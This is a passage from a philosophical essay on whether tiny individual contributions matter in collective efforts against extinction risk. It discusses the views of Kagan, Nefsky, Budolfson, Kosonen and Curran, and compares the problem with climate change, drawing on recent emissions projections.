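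If the day's sales come to 67, no customer makes a difference, because the butcher would have ordered the same two crates after 66 sales. If they come to exactly 50, every customer makes a difference, since any one of them could have prevented the second order by staying away. A customer who has no idea what the total will be should think there is a 1 in 25 chance that it will be a multiple of 25. She therefore has a 1 in 25 chance of causing 25 chickens to suffer, so the expected effect of her purchase is one chicken's suffering. On Kagan's assumption that this outweighs the pleasure of eating the chicken, she shouldn't buy it.

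With the torture machine, by contrast, no single switch seems to change how the victim feels, however many others have been thrown. Kagan argues that this is impossible. Suppose the victim is asked at each setting whether he is in pain. With no switches thrown he says no, and with a thousand thrown he says yes. If each setting felt exactly like the one before it, he would have to give the same answer every time. At least one switch must therefore change how he feels, even if it only makes him hesitate slightly before answering.

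In *Consequentialism and the Problem of Collective Harm* (2011), Julia Nefsky replied that Kagan had not shown that every case contains a trigger. The victim's answer might change when a particular switch is thrown, but this does not show that the switch made things worse, because some other factor could have produced the same change if the switch had stayed off. The dispute is partly about vagueness. *Difference-Making Under Metaphysical Indeterminacy* describes "non-triggering" cases, which have no sharp cutoff, so there may be no fact of the matter about whether a given total is harmful. *What Is the Point of Helping?* sides with Nefsky and calls Kagan's approach untenable.

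The blog post *Apparent Vagueness and Graded Harms* (2013) defends the consequentialist position by arguing that people misdescribe these cases, and that either many contributions each make a very small difference or a few trigger large changes. If some other factor would have made up for the last switch, an earlier switch may have made the difference. The post seems right when the outcome can be measured on a definite scale, since the steps must then add up to the total. When it can't, as may be true of pain, the sum is not well defined and Nefsky's objection has more force. In later work, she argues that a person can help to bring about a result without making a difference to it.

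### Budolfson's buffers

Budolfson grants for the sake of argument that every case contains a trigger, but objects to Kagan's probabilities. In his example, Richard prints 20,000 paper T-shirts at the start of each month and always sells between 14,000 and 16,000. He would print 25,000 the next month only if he sold more than 18,000. A customer who knows this should expect her purchase to have practically no effect on production, because there is almost no chance that exactly 18,001 shirts will sell. Using Kagan's method, she would expect her purchase to lead to about one extra shirt.

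Richard's unsold shirts are a buffer between what customers do and what he does. Budolfson argues that real supply chains have buffers at every stage. Shops and wholesalers routinely throw away some out-of-date meat, and ranchers who lease grazing land from the American government tend to raise as many cattle as their permits allow, even if the price changes slightly. Even small buffers, if they are reliable, make it very unlikely that one purchase will affect the number of animals raised, just as one vote is very unlikely to decide an election when a candidate has a safe lead.

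His objection corresponds to the difference between 50% and 49% in the example of the million participants. It refutes the assumption that a person is equally likely to be at any step. It is consistent with the sum of steps, since some sale still makes Richard print 5,000 more shirts. Kagan accepts something close to this objection. He says that if a reliable informant told a customer that exactly 66 other chickens would sell that day, her purchase would have no expected bad effect. The two philosophers therefore disagree mainly about how much people usually know.

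*Nefsky on Tiny Chances and Tiny Differences* (2020), another blog post, reports that Nefsky also relies on buffers in a later survey article. She divides cases into those where a person has an extremely small chance of making a difference, such as voting, and those where a person could make only a very small difference.

### Which objections apply to extinction

Nefsky's objection is weak against claims about extinction because extinction, unlike pain or haze, does not vary gradually from mild to severe. At the end of the century, either some people will be alive or nobody will, even though vague things, such as distrust between governments, may affect which happens.

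The probabilities could still be vague. Nobody has evidence that fixes the risk of extinction to eight decimal places, so there may be no exact answer to whether one more participant lowers it by 1 in 100 million. Even so, the steps can't all be zero. For any precise set of values for R(k) that is consistent with the evidence and gives a total fall of D, at least one step is D/N or more, though the evidence may not determine which one.

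The problem of imperceptible effects hardly arises either, because a person who helps to prevent extinction slightly reduces the chance that everyone dies, rather than giving each person a benefit too small to feel. Parfit noted that one can plausibly deny that an imperceptible benefit is a benefit, but not that a very small chance is a chance.

Buffers are a more serious problem, especially for political action. Suppose a citizen writes to her representative in support of a treaty on dangerous pathogens. Her letter has to influence an office that receives thousands, then a vote in which most members follow their party, and then negotiations with other governments. A small change can disappear at any of these stages. If the treaty needs two thirds of the legislature and has the support of one third, her letter almost certainly changes nothing, and 1/N of the treaty's effect is far too high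 an estimate of her contribution.

But Budolfson's argument depends on knowledge that people often lack about extinction. Richard's customer knows his usual sales and the sales figure at which he prints more. Few people know how many supporters a treaty needs, or how much safety research would be enough. If the threshold is equally likely to be any number from 1 to N, a member's chance of being pivotal is 1/N however many others join, and her expected effect is D/N again. Her expected effect is smaller if she has good reason to think the effort is far from its threshold, and larger if she has good reason to think it is close.

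This objection applies less to research than to political campaigning, because an experiment can succeed without anyone counting how many people took part. The main weakness of research is that separate attempts may share a false assumption. A field can also have more money than it can use well, like the full water-cart in Parfit's example. A donor can sometimes check for this by asking the organisation what it would do with another $10,000.

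## Whether a tiny chance of making a difference is a reason to take part

A group can lower the risk of extinction only if people join it, and almost everyone who considers joining knows that their own contribution will very probably change nothing. If they all decide that such a small chance is not worth acting on, the group never forms, however much it could have achieved. Governments can partly solve this problem by taxing people and paying others to do the work. But someone first has to campaign for the programme or start the research field, and those people must also decide whether a small chance of making a difference is worth acting on.

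### The No Difference Argument

Kosonen uses the term "No Difference Argument" for the view that a person should ignore her chance of affecting whether an existential catastrophe occurs, because that chance is so small. Shivani, the donor with $10,000, could lower the risk from AI by 1 in 10 billion. If she should ignore so small a reduction, she should spend the money on malaria bednets instead.

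The argument needs a further rule that probabilities below some cut-off count as zero, because a small probability is not automatically negligible. The mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli proposed such a rule in the eighteenth century, and cases like Pascal's Mugging still make it attractive. In that case, a stranger asks Pascal for a little money and promises to reward him, by magic, with a thousand quadrillion happy days in another dimension. Pascal is almost sure that the stranger is lying. But if he weighs every outcome by its probability and sets no limit on how good an outcome can be, a large enough promised reward obliges him to pay. A cut-off would allow him to refuse by treating the tiny chance that the stranger is telling the truth as zero.

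Supporters of ignoring tiny chances have chosen very different cut-offs. Buffon chose 1 in 10,000, the chance that a 56-year-old man would die on a given day, because reasonable people ignore it. Condorcet chose 1 in 144,768, the difference between a 47-year-old man's chance of dying within a day and a 37-year-old's. The contemporary philosopher Bradley Monton ignores only chances below about 1 in 2 quadrillion. He treats fifty coin flips in a row landing tails as something that will not happen, but thinks reasonable people can differ about the exact cut-off.

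Monton's cut-off is far too low to support the No Difference Argument. Shivani's effect on the risk from AI is 200,000 times larger than his cut-off, and her effect on pandemic risk is 40 times larger, so she could dismiss only her gift to asteroid detection. With Buffon's cut-off she could dismiss all three, but anyone who used it consistently would also refuse to pay a penny to avoid a 1 in 20,000 chance of death.

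Voting shows how much the rule differs from expected value, the standard method of multiplying each outcome's value by its probability and adding up the results. By that method, Parfit's voter could have good reason to vote despite her 1 in 100 million chance of deciding the election. Under Buffon's or Condorcet's cut-off, her vote is worth nothing, however many people the result affects. Kosonen points out that anyone who ignores small chances can't use the usual explanation of why such acts are worthwhile.

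If most people followed the rule of ignoring chances below the cut-off and stayed at home on election day, each remaining voter would have a better chance of deciding the result. Eventually that chance would exceed the cut-off, and the rule would no longer justify staying at home. Efforts to prevent extinction often lack this safeguard, because one person's chance of success can stay tiny even when nobody else tries.

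### Which possibilities to ignore

To apply the rule to Shivani, Kosonen distinguishes three states of the world. In the first, AI causes a catastrophe whatever Shivani does. In the second, it causes one only if she gives nothing. In the third, it causes none in either case. If the risk is 0.1%, these states have probabilities of about 0.1%, 1 in 10 billion and 99.9%. Her gift does some good only in the second state, so if she ignores that state, she has no reason to give.

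But Shivani could divide the possibilities in other ways. A catastrophe could happen at any hour and by many routes, and if she describes the states finely enough, the probability of each falls below the cut-off. Kosonen also considers grouping states by how good their outcomes are, which seems less arbitrary. With that grouping, Shivani might ignore her influence even when it is large, because the catastrophes she could prevent differ in how bad they are and each is improbable by itself.

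The rule can also lead her in a circle. Suppose the AI risk is 5% and she ignores any chance below 2%, a cut-off far too high to be sensible but convenient for the arithmetic. She has three options:

- bednets, which save two lives and leave the AI risk at 5%;
- a pure AI project, which lowers the risk to 3%;
- a mixed project, which lowers the risk to 4% and saves one life.

She prefers the pure project to the bednets because it reduces AI risk by two percentage points, which is large enough to matter to her. She prefers the bednets to the mixed project because she ignores a reduction of one point, and the bednets save two lives rather than one. But she also prefers the mixed project to the pure one, because their effects on AI risk differ by only one point and the mixed project saves a life. So whichever option she chooses, she prefers another. If she compares all three at once, she avoids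 this cycle and buys the bednets. Yet she would have chosen the pure project over the bednets if the mixed project had not been an option.

### The asteroid that nobody tries to stop

In Kosonen's most important case, many people all follow the rule. An asteroid is heading for the Earth and will almost certainly hit unless someone stops it. There are many defence systems, each with a tiny chance of success, but if enough operators try, one will probably succeed. Each operator has to make a small sacrifice to try.

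Suppose five million systems each have an independent one-in-a-million chance of stopping the asteroid, which will hit and kill everyone unless at least one attempt succeeds. Each attempt takes its operator an hour of work. If all the operators try, the Earth has a 99.3% chance of surviving. The table shows the choice each operator faces.

| | The asteroid hits whatever she does | Her attempt decides | The asteroid misses whatever she does |
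|---|---|---|---|
| Probability if no one else tries | 99.9999% | 1 in 1 million | 0 |
| Probability if everyone else tries | 0.7% | 1 in 150 million | 99.3% |
| Result if she tries | Collision, and she loses an hour | No collision, and she loses an hour | No collision, and she loses an hour |
| Result if she does nothing | Collision | Collision | No collision |

An operator who uses Condorcet's cut-off ignores the possibility that her attempt decides the outcome, because its probability is far below the cut-off whatever the others do. In the remaining columns, an attempt only uses up an hour of her time, so she does nothing. The other operators reason the same way, so nobody makes an attempt and the asteroid hits.

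An operator who maximises expected value would try, because her hour saves an expected 8,000 lives if nobody else tries and more than 50 if everybody else does.

The operators who do nothing have failed by their own standard. A 99.3% chance of survival is well above any cut-off, so if they compared everyone trying with nobody trying, they would all agree that everyone should try. Parfit calls such a case an Each-We Dilemma, in which each person does better by a theory's standard but all together do worse by it. Unlike people in a Prisoner's Dilemma, who have conflicting aims, the operators all want the same thing and accept the same theory.

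Some people ignore improbable outcomes rather than small chances of influencing an outcome. They face a similar dilemma if there are many asteroids, each with a tiny chance of hitting the Earth, and each operator can aim at only one. No single asteroid seems worth aiming at, although one of them will probably hit.

### Counting the group's chance

Kosonen's remedy is a principle she calls Collective Difference-Making. Under this principle, a person should take other people's choices into account and consider whether the group has a non-negligible chance of making a difference. The operators together have such a chance, so each should try.

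People could follow this principle by choosing a cut-off so low that Each-We Dilemmas never arise. Alternatively, they could treat everybody's choices as if one person faced them one after another, and ignore small chances only if the combined probability is also small. Monton and the philosopher Nicholas Smith recommend something similar for one person's choices over a lifetime.

The principle does not give people a reason to pay Pascal's mugger. Either he has magical powers or he doesn't, and the chance that he does is the same however many people pay him. His victims' chances of a reward are therefore not independent, so even an enormous group of them has only a tiny chance of a reward and can ignore it.

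Kosonen thinks that donors to AI safety together have a non-negligible chance of making a difference, because $1 billion would lower the risk by at least 1 in 100,000. That is above Condorcet's cut-off but only a tenth of Buffon's, so donors who used Buffon's would ignore even their combined effect, unless the risk was larger or the money more effective than she assumes. Any group that can materially reduce extinction risk avoids this problem, because a material reduction is at least 1 in 1,000, ten times Buffon's cut-off.

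She argues that the No Difference Argument fails whether or not Collective Difference-Making is correct, and she does not claim to have proved the principle. If the principle is correct, Shivani has to consider what she and other donors could achieve together, and she cannot dismiss the cause because her own chance of making a difference is tiny. If it is incorrect, people who ignore small probabilities cannot escape Each-We Dilemmas, which is a good reason not to ignore small probabilities.

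### Why the group's chance might matter to one member

Kosonen considers four justifications for the principle. Some philosophers, including Alexander Dietz, believe that groups have reasons to act just as individuals do, even if their members have never coordinated. On this view, the operators together have a reason to stop the asteroid, and each has a reason to do her part. It is less clear what an operator should do if she knows nobody else will try, because then there is no joint effort for her to join.

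Nefsky's idea that people can help without making a difference gives another reason to take part. A vote can help a candidate in this way only if the outcome is still uncertain when the person votes, the outcome depends partly on whether enough people vote for the candidate, and it is uncertain whether enough will. Attempts to prevent extinction seem to meet these conditions. However, Nefsky has doubted whether cases like Asteroid, where each person has a tiny chance of success regardless of what others do, are cases of collective harm. Her account therefore seems to fit political campaigns better than independent research projects.

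Rule-consequentialists believe people should follow the rules whose acceptance would have the best consequences. A rule of trying to stop asteroids would presumably have much better consequences than a rule of ignoring small chances. But a rule that works well when everybody accepts it may be a poor guide when others don't. The operators have to act without knowing which rule the others accept.

The remaining justification comes from evidential decision theory, which recommends the act with the best expected outcome given that one performs it, whether or not the act causes that outcome. An operator might reasonably treat her own decision as evidence of what similar operators will decide. Suppose she expects nobody else to try if she doesn't, but expects 1% of the others to try if she does. Those 50,000 attempts would have about a 5% chance of saving the Earth, which is too large for her to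 ignore. However, her decision may be poor evidence about the others, in which case this justification fails.

### Who belongs to the group

Kosonen acknowledges several problems with the principle. One is that it isn't obvious who belongs to the group, including whether small children, animals, AI systems or intelligent aliens count as members. An evidential decision theorist can include others in proportion to how similar they are to her. Alternatively, the group could include only people engaged in the same joint project.

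A narrow definition of the group can produce new Each-We Dilemmas. Suppose a separate asteroid threatens each of many planets, and each planet has one defence system with a tiny chance of success. If the operators consider only their own planets, none tries and every planet perishes, even though at least one planet would probably survive if they all tried. But defining the group very broadly might mean that people can never ignore a small chance, because the group would contain so many agents.

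Under the broad definition, what an operator should do also depends on people she can never affect. If hers is the only threatened planet, she should do nothing. If she learns that millions of distant planets are in the same position, she should try, although this changes neither her own asteroid nor her chance of stopping it. The original case is equally odd. An operator's attempt has a 1 in 1 million chance of deciding the outcome if no one else tries, but only a 1 in 150 million chance if everyone else does. Yet the principle gives her a reason to try only if others could try too, even though her attempt would do the most good if she had the only system.

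People usually don't know how many others face similar choices. Kosonen replies that many moral theories require information that nobody has, but she admits that the problem may be worse for hers. Suppose someone thinks there is a tiny probability that countless other people are in her position. Her policy on tiny probabilities then supports itself, whichever policy it is. If she ignores them, she considers only a small group and can keep ignoring them. If she takes them seriously, she considers an enormous group and has to keep doing so.

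Kosonen does not settle whether it is enough that other people face similar choices, or whether they must also be willing to act on small chances. She also leaves open whether people working on unrelated problems can belong to the same group, and what to do if members assign different probabilities to the same event. These details matter in practice because a small project on pandemics might pass the cut-off only if its staff may count everybody who works on extinction risk, rather than just one another.

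### Comparing only the options one has

Michael St Jules, commenting on the *Summary* of Kosonen's paper, objects to the principle. He argues that an agent who cares only about how well people's lives go should compare the options open to her. She can estimate what will happen if she donates and if she doesn't, but she cannot choose what everybody else does. He therefore sees no reason for her to care about the probability that everybody could bring about together.

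He thinks rule utilitarianism and evidential decision theory are the most promising replies for a utilitarian, but neither fully persuades him. Adopting a rule because it would be best if everybody followed it could lead to worse results when they don't. He finds evidential decision theory plausible, but doubts that one person's choice is good evidence about the choices of enough other people to matter. The exception is if there are very many similar agents elsewhere in a vast universe or multiverse, and he thinks there probably are. He also grants that ignoring small differences in probability may be a mistake for some other reason.

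If St Jules is right, Collective Difference-Making is false. Kosonen has already allowed for this, because she thinks that if the principle is false, the rule is vulnerable to Each-We Dilemmas. A defender of the No Difference Argument must therefore also deny that such dilemmas count against a theory. St Jules doubts that they matter much, because nobody can choose the policy that everyone follows.

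Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues (2022), in *On the desire to make a difference*, give some reason to think that they do matter. They discuss people who want the world to go well but get a bad result when they act on their preferences. This can happen through bad luck alone, as when two friends who want to meet for lunch guess wrongly and go to different restaurants. In other cases the preferences themselves cause the bad result.

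Greaves and colleagues prove that this fault never affects people who maximise expected value and share the same values and beliefs. Such people agree on the expected value of every combination of choices they could make together. If all the others play their parts in the best combination, no member can do better by choosing differently, because the resulting combination would have an expected value no higher. They may still fail to reach the best combination if they cannot communicate, but their preferences don't prevent them from settling on it.

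The rule of ignoring small probabilities does not have this advantage. Suppose a million defence systems each cover one possible path of the asteroid, and it must take one of those paths. If all the operators use their systems, success is certain. But each operator has only a one-in-a-million chance of covering the right path, whatever the others do, so under Condorcet's cut-off she does nothing. If one person controlled all million systems, the same cut-off would allow her to use them, because her chance of success would be 100%. Someone who cares only about whether people survive seems to have no reason to treat these cases differently. St Jules could reply that the cases differ in what a single person can choose, and Greaves and colleagues admit that their argument against such preferences is not conclusive.

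Kosonen's dilemma is strongest against people who recommend the rule to everybody. If everybody followed it, the result would be bad by the rule's own standard. The dilemma is weaker against someone who only wants to know what she should do, given how others will behave. She still faces the problems of circular preferences and arbitrary states, which arise even for a person acting alone. She could avoid both by giving her tiny chance its ordinary weight in an expected-value calculation, without appealing to the group, but she would then need another answer to Pascal's mugger.

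### Disliking the risk of achieving nothing

Some people set no cut-off below which they ignore a chance, but are still reluctant to act on a small one because they dislike the idea that their effort might prove useless. Greaves and colleagues call this attitude difference-making risk aversion, and they think it is common among people who are trying to do good. In their example, Evie has $1,000 to give away and believes that reducing extinction risk does more good in expectation than global health work. She gives to global health anyway, because her gift would have perhaps a one in a trillion trillion chance of preventing extinction.

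They show with a small example that this attitude can make things worse for everyone. Rio and Renzo each choose between a safe project and a risky one. The safe project saves two lives for certain but also does harm equivalent to losing half a life. The risky project saves either four lives or none, with equal probability. The two risky projects are linked so that if both men choose them, exactly one succeeds. The table shows the total lives saved, after subtracting the harm.

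| | Renzo chooses safe | Renzo chooses risky |
|---|---|---|
| Rio chooses safe | 3 | 1.5 or 5.5 |
| Rio chooses risky | 1.5 or 5.5 | 4 |

The risky project saves two lives in expectation and the safe one saves 1.5. But suppose each man values the difference he makes at the square root of the number of lives he saves, a standard way to represent risk aversion. The safe project is then worth √1.5, or about 1.22, to him, and the risky one is worth half of √4, or 1. Both men therefore choose the safe project and together save three lives, when they could have saved four for certain by both choosing the risky one.

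Research on extinction risk could easily have this structure. If two teams test opposite assumptions about how a pathogen spreads, one team will fail, but the field may be sure to find a defence. Researchers unwilling to risk being on the team that fails will choose safer and less useful projects.

The attitude can also mislead a person who acts alone. Suppose that if she does nothing, a coin toss will leave the world with 10 units of good or none. She can add 10 units whichever way the coin lands, so the world ends up with 20 or 10. Or she can add nothing if the world has 10 and add 21 if it has none, so it ends up with 10 or 21. An even chance of 10 or 21 is clearly better for the world than an even chance of 10 or 20. But if she is risk-averse about her own contribution, she may choose the first option because she is certain to add 10 units.

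Risk aversion about how the world turns out may instead strengthen the case for preventing catastrophes, though Greaves and colleagues think it can go either way. People could also be risk-averse about what their group achieves rather than what they achieve themselves. Rio and Renzo would then both choose the risky project. But they would have to explain why the relevant group is the two of them and not everybody, and Greaves and colleagues suspect that explaining this would lead them back to simply wanting the world to go well.

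### Comparing people's claims one by one

Contractualists hold that an act must be justifiable to each person it affects, and they usually compare individuals' claims without adding them together. Curran (2025), in *Longtermism and aggregation*, considers a philanthropist, Arthur, who can either pay for treatment that will almost certainly save ten dying patients or fund AI security research that lowers a country's risk of a fatal catastrophe from 10 in 10 million to 5 in 10 million. The country has 100 million inhabitants, so the research saves 50 lives in expectation. But each patient has a much stronger claim than any inhabitant, because the treatment will almost certainly save her life, while the research only slightly improves an inhabitant's chance of survival. If Arthur compares these claims one at a time, he has to pay for the treatment.

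Some contractualists let weaker claims add up if they are strong enough to be relevant to the stronger ones. Curran doubts that tiny risks of death qualify, since it would be wrong to let a child choke to death to avoid the very small risk of a fatal accident in crossing the road to help her. Other contractualists look at who would actually die, not at each person's prospects beforehand. That would favour the research if the inhabitants' risks were independent, because Arthur could then expect about 50 more of them to die without it. But an extinction catastrophe would kill either everyone or no one, so he can be almost certain that nobody will die because he chose the patients.

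Curran stresses that these claims are weak mainly because the intervention reduces the risk so little, not because the risk is small to begin with. So if a large group lowered everyone's chance of death by one percentage point, each person's claim to its help would be 100 million times as strong as her claim to a gift that lowered it by 1 in 10 billion. Contractualists might still give priority to preventing ten certain deaths. Curran finds it plausible that a moral theory should at least permit people to work on catastrophic risks. She finds it equally plausible that nobody should let a man die to spare any number of train passengers a delay, and she suspects that no theory can consistently accommodate both judgements.

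## How far the analogy with climate change holds

Many people who hope that joint effort can prevent extinction have climate change in mind, where billions of tiny contributions have plainly added up to something large. Set out as an argument, the comparison runs as follows:

1. One person's emissions hardly affect the climate.
2. Joint cuts in emissions limit warming substantially.
3. Extinction risk has the same structure as climate change.
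4. So joint effort can lower extinction risk substantially too.

The premise about joint cuts combines a claim about physics with a claim about politics. If people stopped emitting carbon dioxide, the planet would more or less stop warming, and hardly anyone who accepts climate science disputes this. The only evidence on whether people will cut their emissions is the record of the past few decades. The premise about structure requires the two problems to be similar only in ways that affect whether joint effort works. The physical differences between pathogens and greenhouse gases don't matter for this purpose, but it may matter a great deal that nobody can measure extinction risk the way we measure temperature.

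### The warming from one lifetime of emissions

In its 2021 assessment, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) estimated that every trillion tonnes of carbon dioxide warms the world by about 0.45°C, with a likely range of 0.27–0.63°C. Someone in a rich country might be responsible for 1,000 tonnes over a lifetime, which is what the whole world emits in about eight tenths of a second. The resulting warming is

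0.45 × 1,000 / 1,000,000,000,000 = 0.00000000045°C, or 4.5 × 10^-10 °C.

No thermometer could detect the warming caused by one person who emits 1,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide. But a billion such people emit a trillion tonnes, which warms the world by 0.45°C.

This arithmetic can be roughly checked against an estimate from the United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP). Mail & Guardian's *UN warns world will exceed 1.5°C global warming target* (2026) reports UNEP's estimate that five more years of emissions at the current level would add about 200 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide and raise peak warming by around 0.1°C. The IPCC's ratio gives 0.09°C for the same emissions.

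The calculation is simple because warming is almost proportional to the total carbon dioxide that people have ever emitted. As the gas builds up in the atmosphere, each further tonne traps a little less heat, but the oceans and forests also absorb a smaller share of it, and the two effects nearly cancel. A tonne therefore causes about the same warming whatever other people emit. In the terms used earlier for a group of N people, each step is close to D/N, so an emitter, unlike a voter, does not have to wonder whether she is pivotal.

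### Whether one person's emissions do any harm

A rise of 4.5 × 10^-10 °C could still be harmless. In *It's Not My Fault*, Sinnott-Armstrong (2005) imagines driving a petrol-hungry car for fun on a Sunday afternoon. He argues that global warming will happen whether or not he takes the drive, and that nobody can trace any storm, flood or heatwave to it. He compares the drive to pouring a quart of water into a river that is about to flood because of torrential rain. He goes through a long list of moral principles and finds none that shows the drive to be wrong. He also thinks that governments must act and that citizens should press them to, so he accepts that joint cuts matter but denies that his own do.

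Several philosophers have replied by estimating the harm that individual emissions cause. Nolt (2011), in *How Harmful Are the Average American's Greenhouse Gas Emissions?*, estimated that an average American's lifetime emissions are about one two-billionth of the relevant total. Since climate change might kill or seriously harm billions of people over the next thousand years, he concluded that each American is responsible for the death or serious suffering of one or two of them. Hiller (2011), in *Climate Change and Individual Responsibility*, applied the same reasoning to the Sunday drive and calculated that its expected harm is comparable to ruining one person's afternoon.

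*Climate Matters* (Broome 2012) estimates that the lifetime emissions of a typical person in a rich country, about 800 tonnes of carbon dioxide, destroy more than six months of healthy human life. *The mortality cost of carbon* (Bressler 2021) estimates that emitting 4,434 tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2020 would cause one extra death by 2100. Parncutt (2019) proposed a round figure of one death for every 1,000 tonnes of carbon burned (about 3,700 tonnes of carbon dioxide). The table converts these results to the 1,000 tonnes in the example.

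| Estimate | Harm from 1,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide |
|---|---|
| Broome | More than seven months of healthy life |
| Bressler | 0.23 deaths by 2100 |
| Parncutt | 0.27 deaths |

The agreement between Bressler and Parncutt means less than it seems to, because either number could easily be several times too high or too low. Bressler counted only deaths from heat and cold, which leaves out floods, failed harvests and war. But he also assumed the world would warm by 4.1°C by 2100, far more than forecasters now expect under current policies. With 2.4°C of warming, his estimate of deaths per tonne was about half as large. Parncutt's rule comes from a rough guess that 2°C of warming would eventually kill a billion people.

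In *Against Denialism* (2019), Broome responds to philosophers who say that one person's emissions do no harm. The atmosphere is chaotic, so a small disturbance changes which storms form a few decades later. A Sunday drive may therefore lead to a typhoon that kills many people, or prevent one, and nobody will ever know which. Because a warmer world is on average more dangerous, the drive's expected harm is above zero even though its actual effect could be good. This holds even though Sinnott-Armstrong is right that nobody can trace a particular flood to a particular car.

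He has not given up the position. In 2018 he and Ewan Kingston argued that the dangers of climate change emerge only at a large scale, and that the gas from a single drive is neither necessary nor sufficient for any of them. Adding up individual emissions makes this hard to accept. If a billion lifetimes of emissions cause a measurable number of deaths, some of those lifetimes must raise the number, and an emitter who doesn't know which ones must allow that hers may be among them.

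A better objection is that one person's choice may not change how much greenhouse gas reaches the atmosphere. If a passenger cancels her ticket, the airline may fly the same plane with an empty seat. Budolfson's point about buffers applies to such purchases, but not to petrol a driver burns in her own car.

One person's emissions hardly affect the climate, but the expected harm from a lifetime of them is large enough for most people to care about. On Kosonen's cautious inputs, Shivani's $10,000 gift to AI safety saves 0.8 lives in expectation, about three times the number of deaths that 1,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide would cause on Bressler's estimate.

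### What joint effort has achieved

McLaughlin (2024), in *Existential Risk, Climate Change, and Nonideal Justice*, notes that philosophers describe the record of climate policy very differently, though they are presumably all describing the same facts. John Halstead uses climate change to illustrate how societies make progress once enough people are motivated, and William MacAskill writes of "great progress". Henry Shue, by contrast, calls political action on the climate "shamefully and pathetically unambitious" and says that politicians have largely wasted three decades.

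Forecasts of warming have fallen since governments adopted the Paris Agreement in 2015, when the expected warming was 3–3.5°C, according to Tạp chí Môi trường's *New climate pledges only slightly lower dangerous global warming projections*. In October 2026 UNEP projected 2.8°C on current policies. A month later, Climate Action Tracker's *Warming Projections Global Update* (2026) gave 2.7°C by 2100, with a range from 2.2°C to 3.4°C. UNEP's figure is 0.2–0.7°C below the 2015 forecast. By the IPCC's ratio of warming to emissions, that corresponds to between 0.4 and 1.6 trillion tonnes of carbon dioxide, or 11 to 39 years of emissions at the present rate, which is far more than any individual could prevent.

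But these forecasts depend on emission cuts that people have mostly not yet made, and the forecasts have stopped improving. The table gives recent projections, with the figures for 2024 and 2025 taken from the University of Oxford's *Emissions Gap Report 2025* (2025), a summary of UNEP's findings.

| Projection | Current policies | If countries carry out their pledges for 2030 and 2035 |
|---|---|---|
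| UNEP, 2024 | 3.1°C | 2.6–2.8°C |
| UNEP, 2025 | 2.8°C | 2.3–2.5°C |
| UNEP, 2026 | 2.8°C | 2.6°C |
| Climate Action Tracker, 2026 | 2.7°C | 2.6°C |

If governments also kept every promise to reach net-zero emissions, UNEP would expect about 2.1°C of warming and Climate Action Tracker 1.9°C.

### Who or what deserves the credit

Part of the fall in projected warming came from changes in method. UNEP's projection for current policies dropped by 0.3°C between 2024 and 2025, and a third of that drop was due to a new method of calculation. Inside Climate News' *New UN Report Warns of Lagging Climate Action* attributes the rest to updated national plans and new measures. But Climate Action Tracker's projection rose from 2.6°C to 2.7°C in 2026, mostly because the researchers updated their historical data and refined their estimates of what existing policies will do. Since new data and methods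 can move a projection by a tenth of a degree in one year, they may account for a good part of the change since 2015.

The evidence that policy has helped is fairly good. Scripps News' *UN report calls out US emissions, says world can no longer avoid* (2026) reports that UNEP's researchers reviewed more than 220 climate policies and found that many had cut emissions. UNEP also gives the Paris Agreement a key role in lowering the projections, according to Balkan Green Energy News' *By the end of the century, the planet will be 2.8°C warmer* (2025). That is weaker evidence, because UNEP is part of the same system of international cooperation and the projections could have fallen after the agreement for other reasons.

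Cheap clean technology has clearly done a lot to limit emissions. Scripps News adds that since 2015, renewable capacity has grown three times as fast as forecasters expected, and solar power seven times as fast. Energy Transitions Commission's *Energy Transition Monitor 2026* (2026) says that clean technologies are spreading because they increasingly make more economic sense than fossil fuels, and that progress is fast only in sectors where they already do. LBC's *World faces ‘irrecoverable overshoot’ on warming without rapid action* (2026) reports that analysts expect carbon emissions from fossil fuels to fall by 0.4% in 2026 because of solar power, wind power and the conflict with Iran.

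Solar panels became cheap largely because governments in Germany, Japan, China and elsewhere paid people to install them when they were expensive, which gave manufacturers a reason to expand and improve. Policy therefore deserves part of the credit given to cheap technology. An early subsidy may have prevented more emissions in countries that never paid for it than in the country that did. Nobody can say with confidence how many tenths of a degree of warming policy and cheap technology have each prevented.

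### Rising emissions and missed targets

Emissions have not clearly begun to fall. The world emitted greenhouse gases equivalent to 58.4 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2025, according to UNEP's summary in Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026). That was about 0.1 billion tonnes less than in 2024, but the estimate has a margin of error of 5.5 billion tonnes, so UNEP could not tell whether emissions were rising or falling. Growth has slowed from 1.7% a year between 1990 and 2016 to 0.8% a year over the past decade. During that decade, 63 countries cut their emissions by a total of 1.8 billion tonnes, while 124 countries increased theirs by 7.2 billion, four times as much.

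In the Paris Agreement, governments agreed to hold warming well below 2°C and to try to limit it to 1.5°C. UNEP now considers it impossible to stay within 1.5°C, even allowing for a temporary excess of 0.1°C. On the best path still open, warming would peak at 1.7–1.8°C around the middle of the century, with an even chance of returning to 1.5°C by 2100. This path would require countries to cut emissions from 2025 levels by 18% by 2030 and 45% by 2035. Their latest pledges, if carried out in full, would cut emissions by 5–8% by 2030 and 11–15% by 2035. The path would also require removing about 320 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air, and UNEP is unsure whether this can be done.

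These failures are not new. In 2025 Inger Andersen, UNEP's director, said that countries had tried three times to deliver on the Paris Agreement and had missed each time, the Mail & Guardian reported. By September that year, only 60 countries had submitted or announced targets for 2035. Climate Action Tracker judges that action has stalled for five years, as retreats in some places cancelled out advances in others. Delay also makes the task harder. The old path to 1.5°C, which began in 2019, required emissions to fall by 5% a year, while the new, less ambitious path requires them to fall by 5.7% a year.

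Both Halstead and Shue can therefore cite evidence. Loosely coordinated governments, helped by cheap technology, have slowed the growth of emissions and probably reduced future warming by some tenths of a degree, but they have not met their own goal. This partial success matters less in an argument about extinction, because a group that removes only a small part of a danger may leave nearly everyone as exposed as before.

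### Climate change as an extinction risk

If warming itself threatened to wipe out humanity, climate policy would be an example of reducing extinction risk rather than an analogy for it. Ord estimates the risk from climate change at 1 in 1,000 and finds it difficult to see how even 13°C of warming could directly threaten human survival, since people could still grow crops in some regions. MacAskill similarly expects temperate regions to cope relatively well with 7–10°C of warming.

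McLaughlin doubts that anyone knows enough to be so reassuring. Scientists have done little research on very high warming, and some climate scientists have sharply criticised MacAskill's claims. McLaughlin also thinks it is a mistake to focus on the direct effects of heat, because climate change is much more likely to cause catastrophe by contributing to wars, epidemics and failing institutions. He does not claim that extinction is likely.

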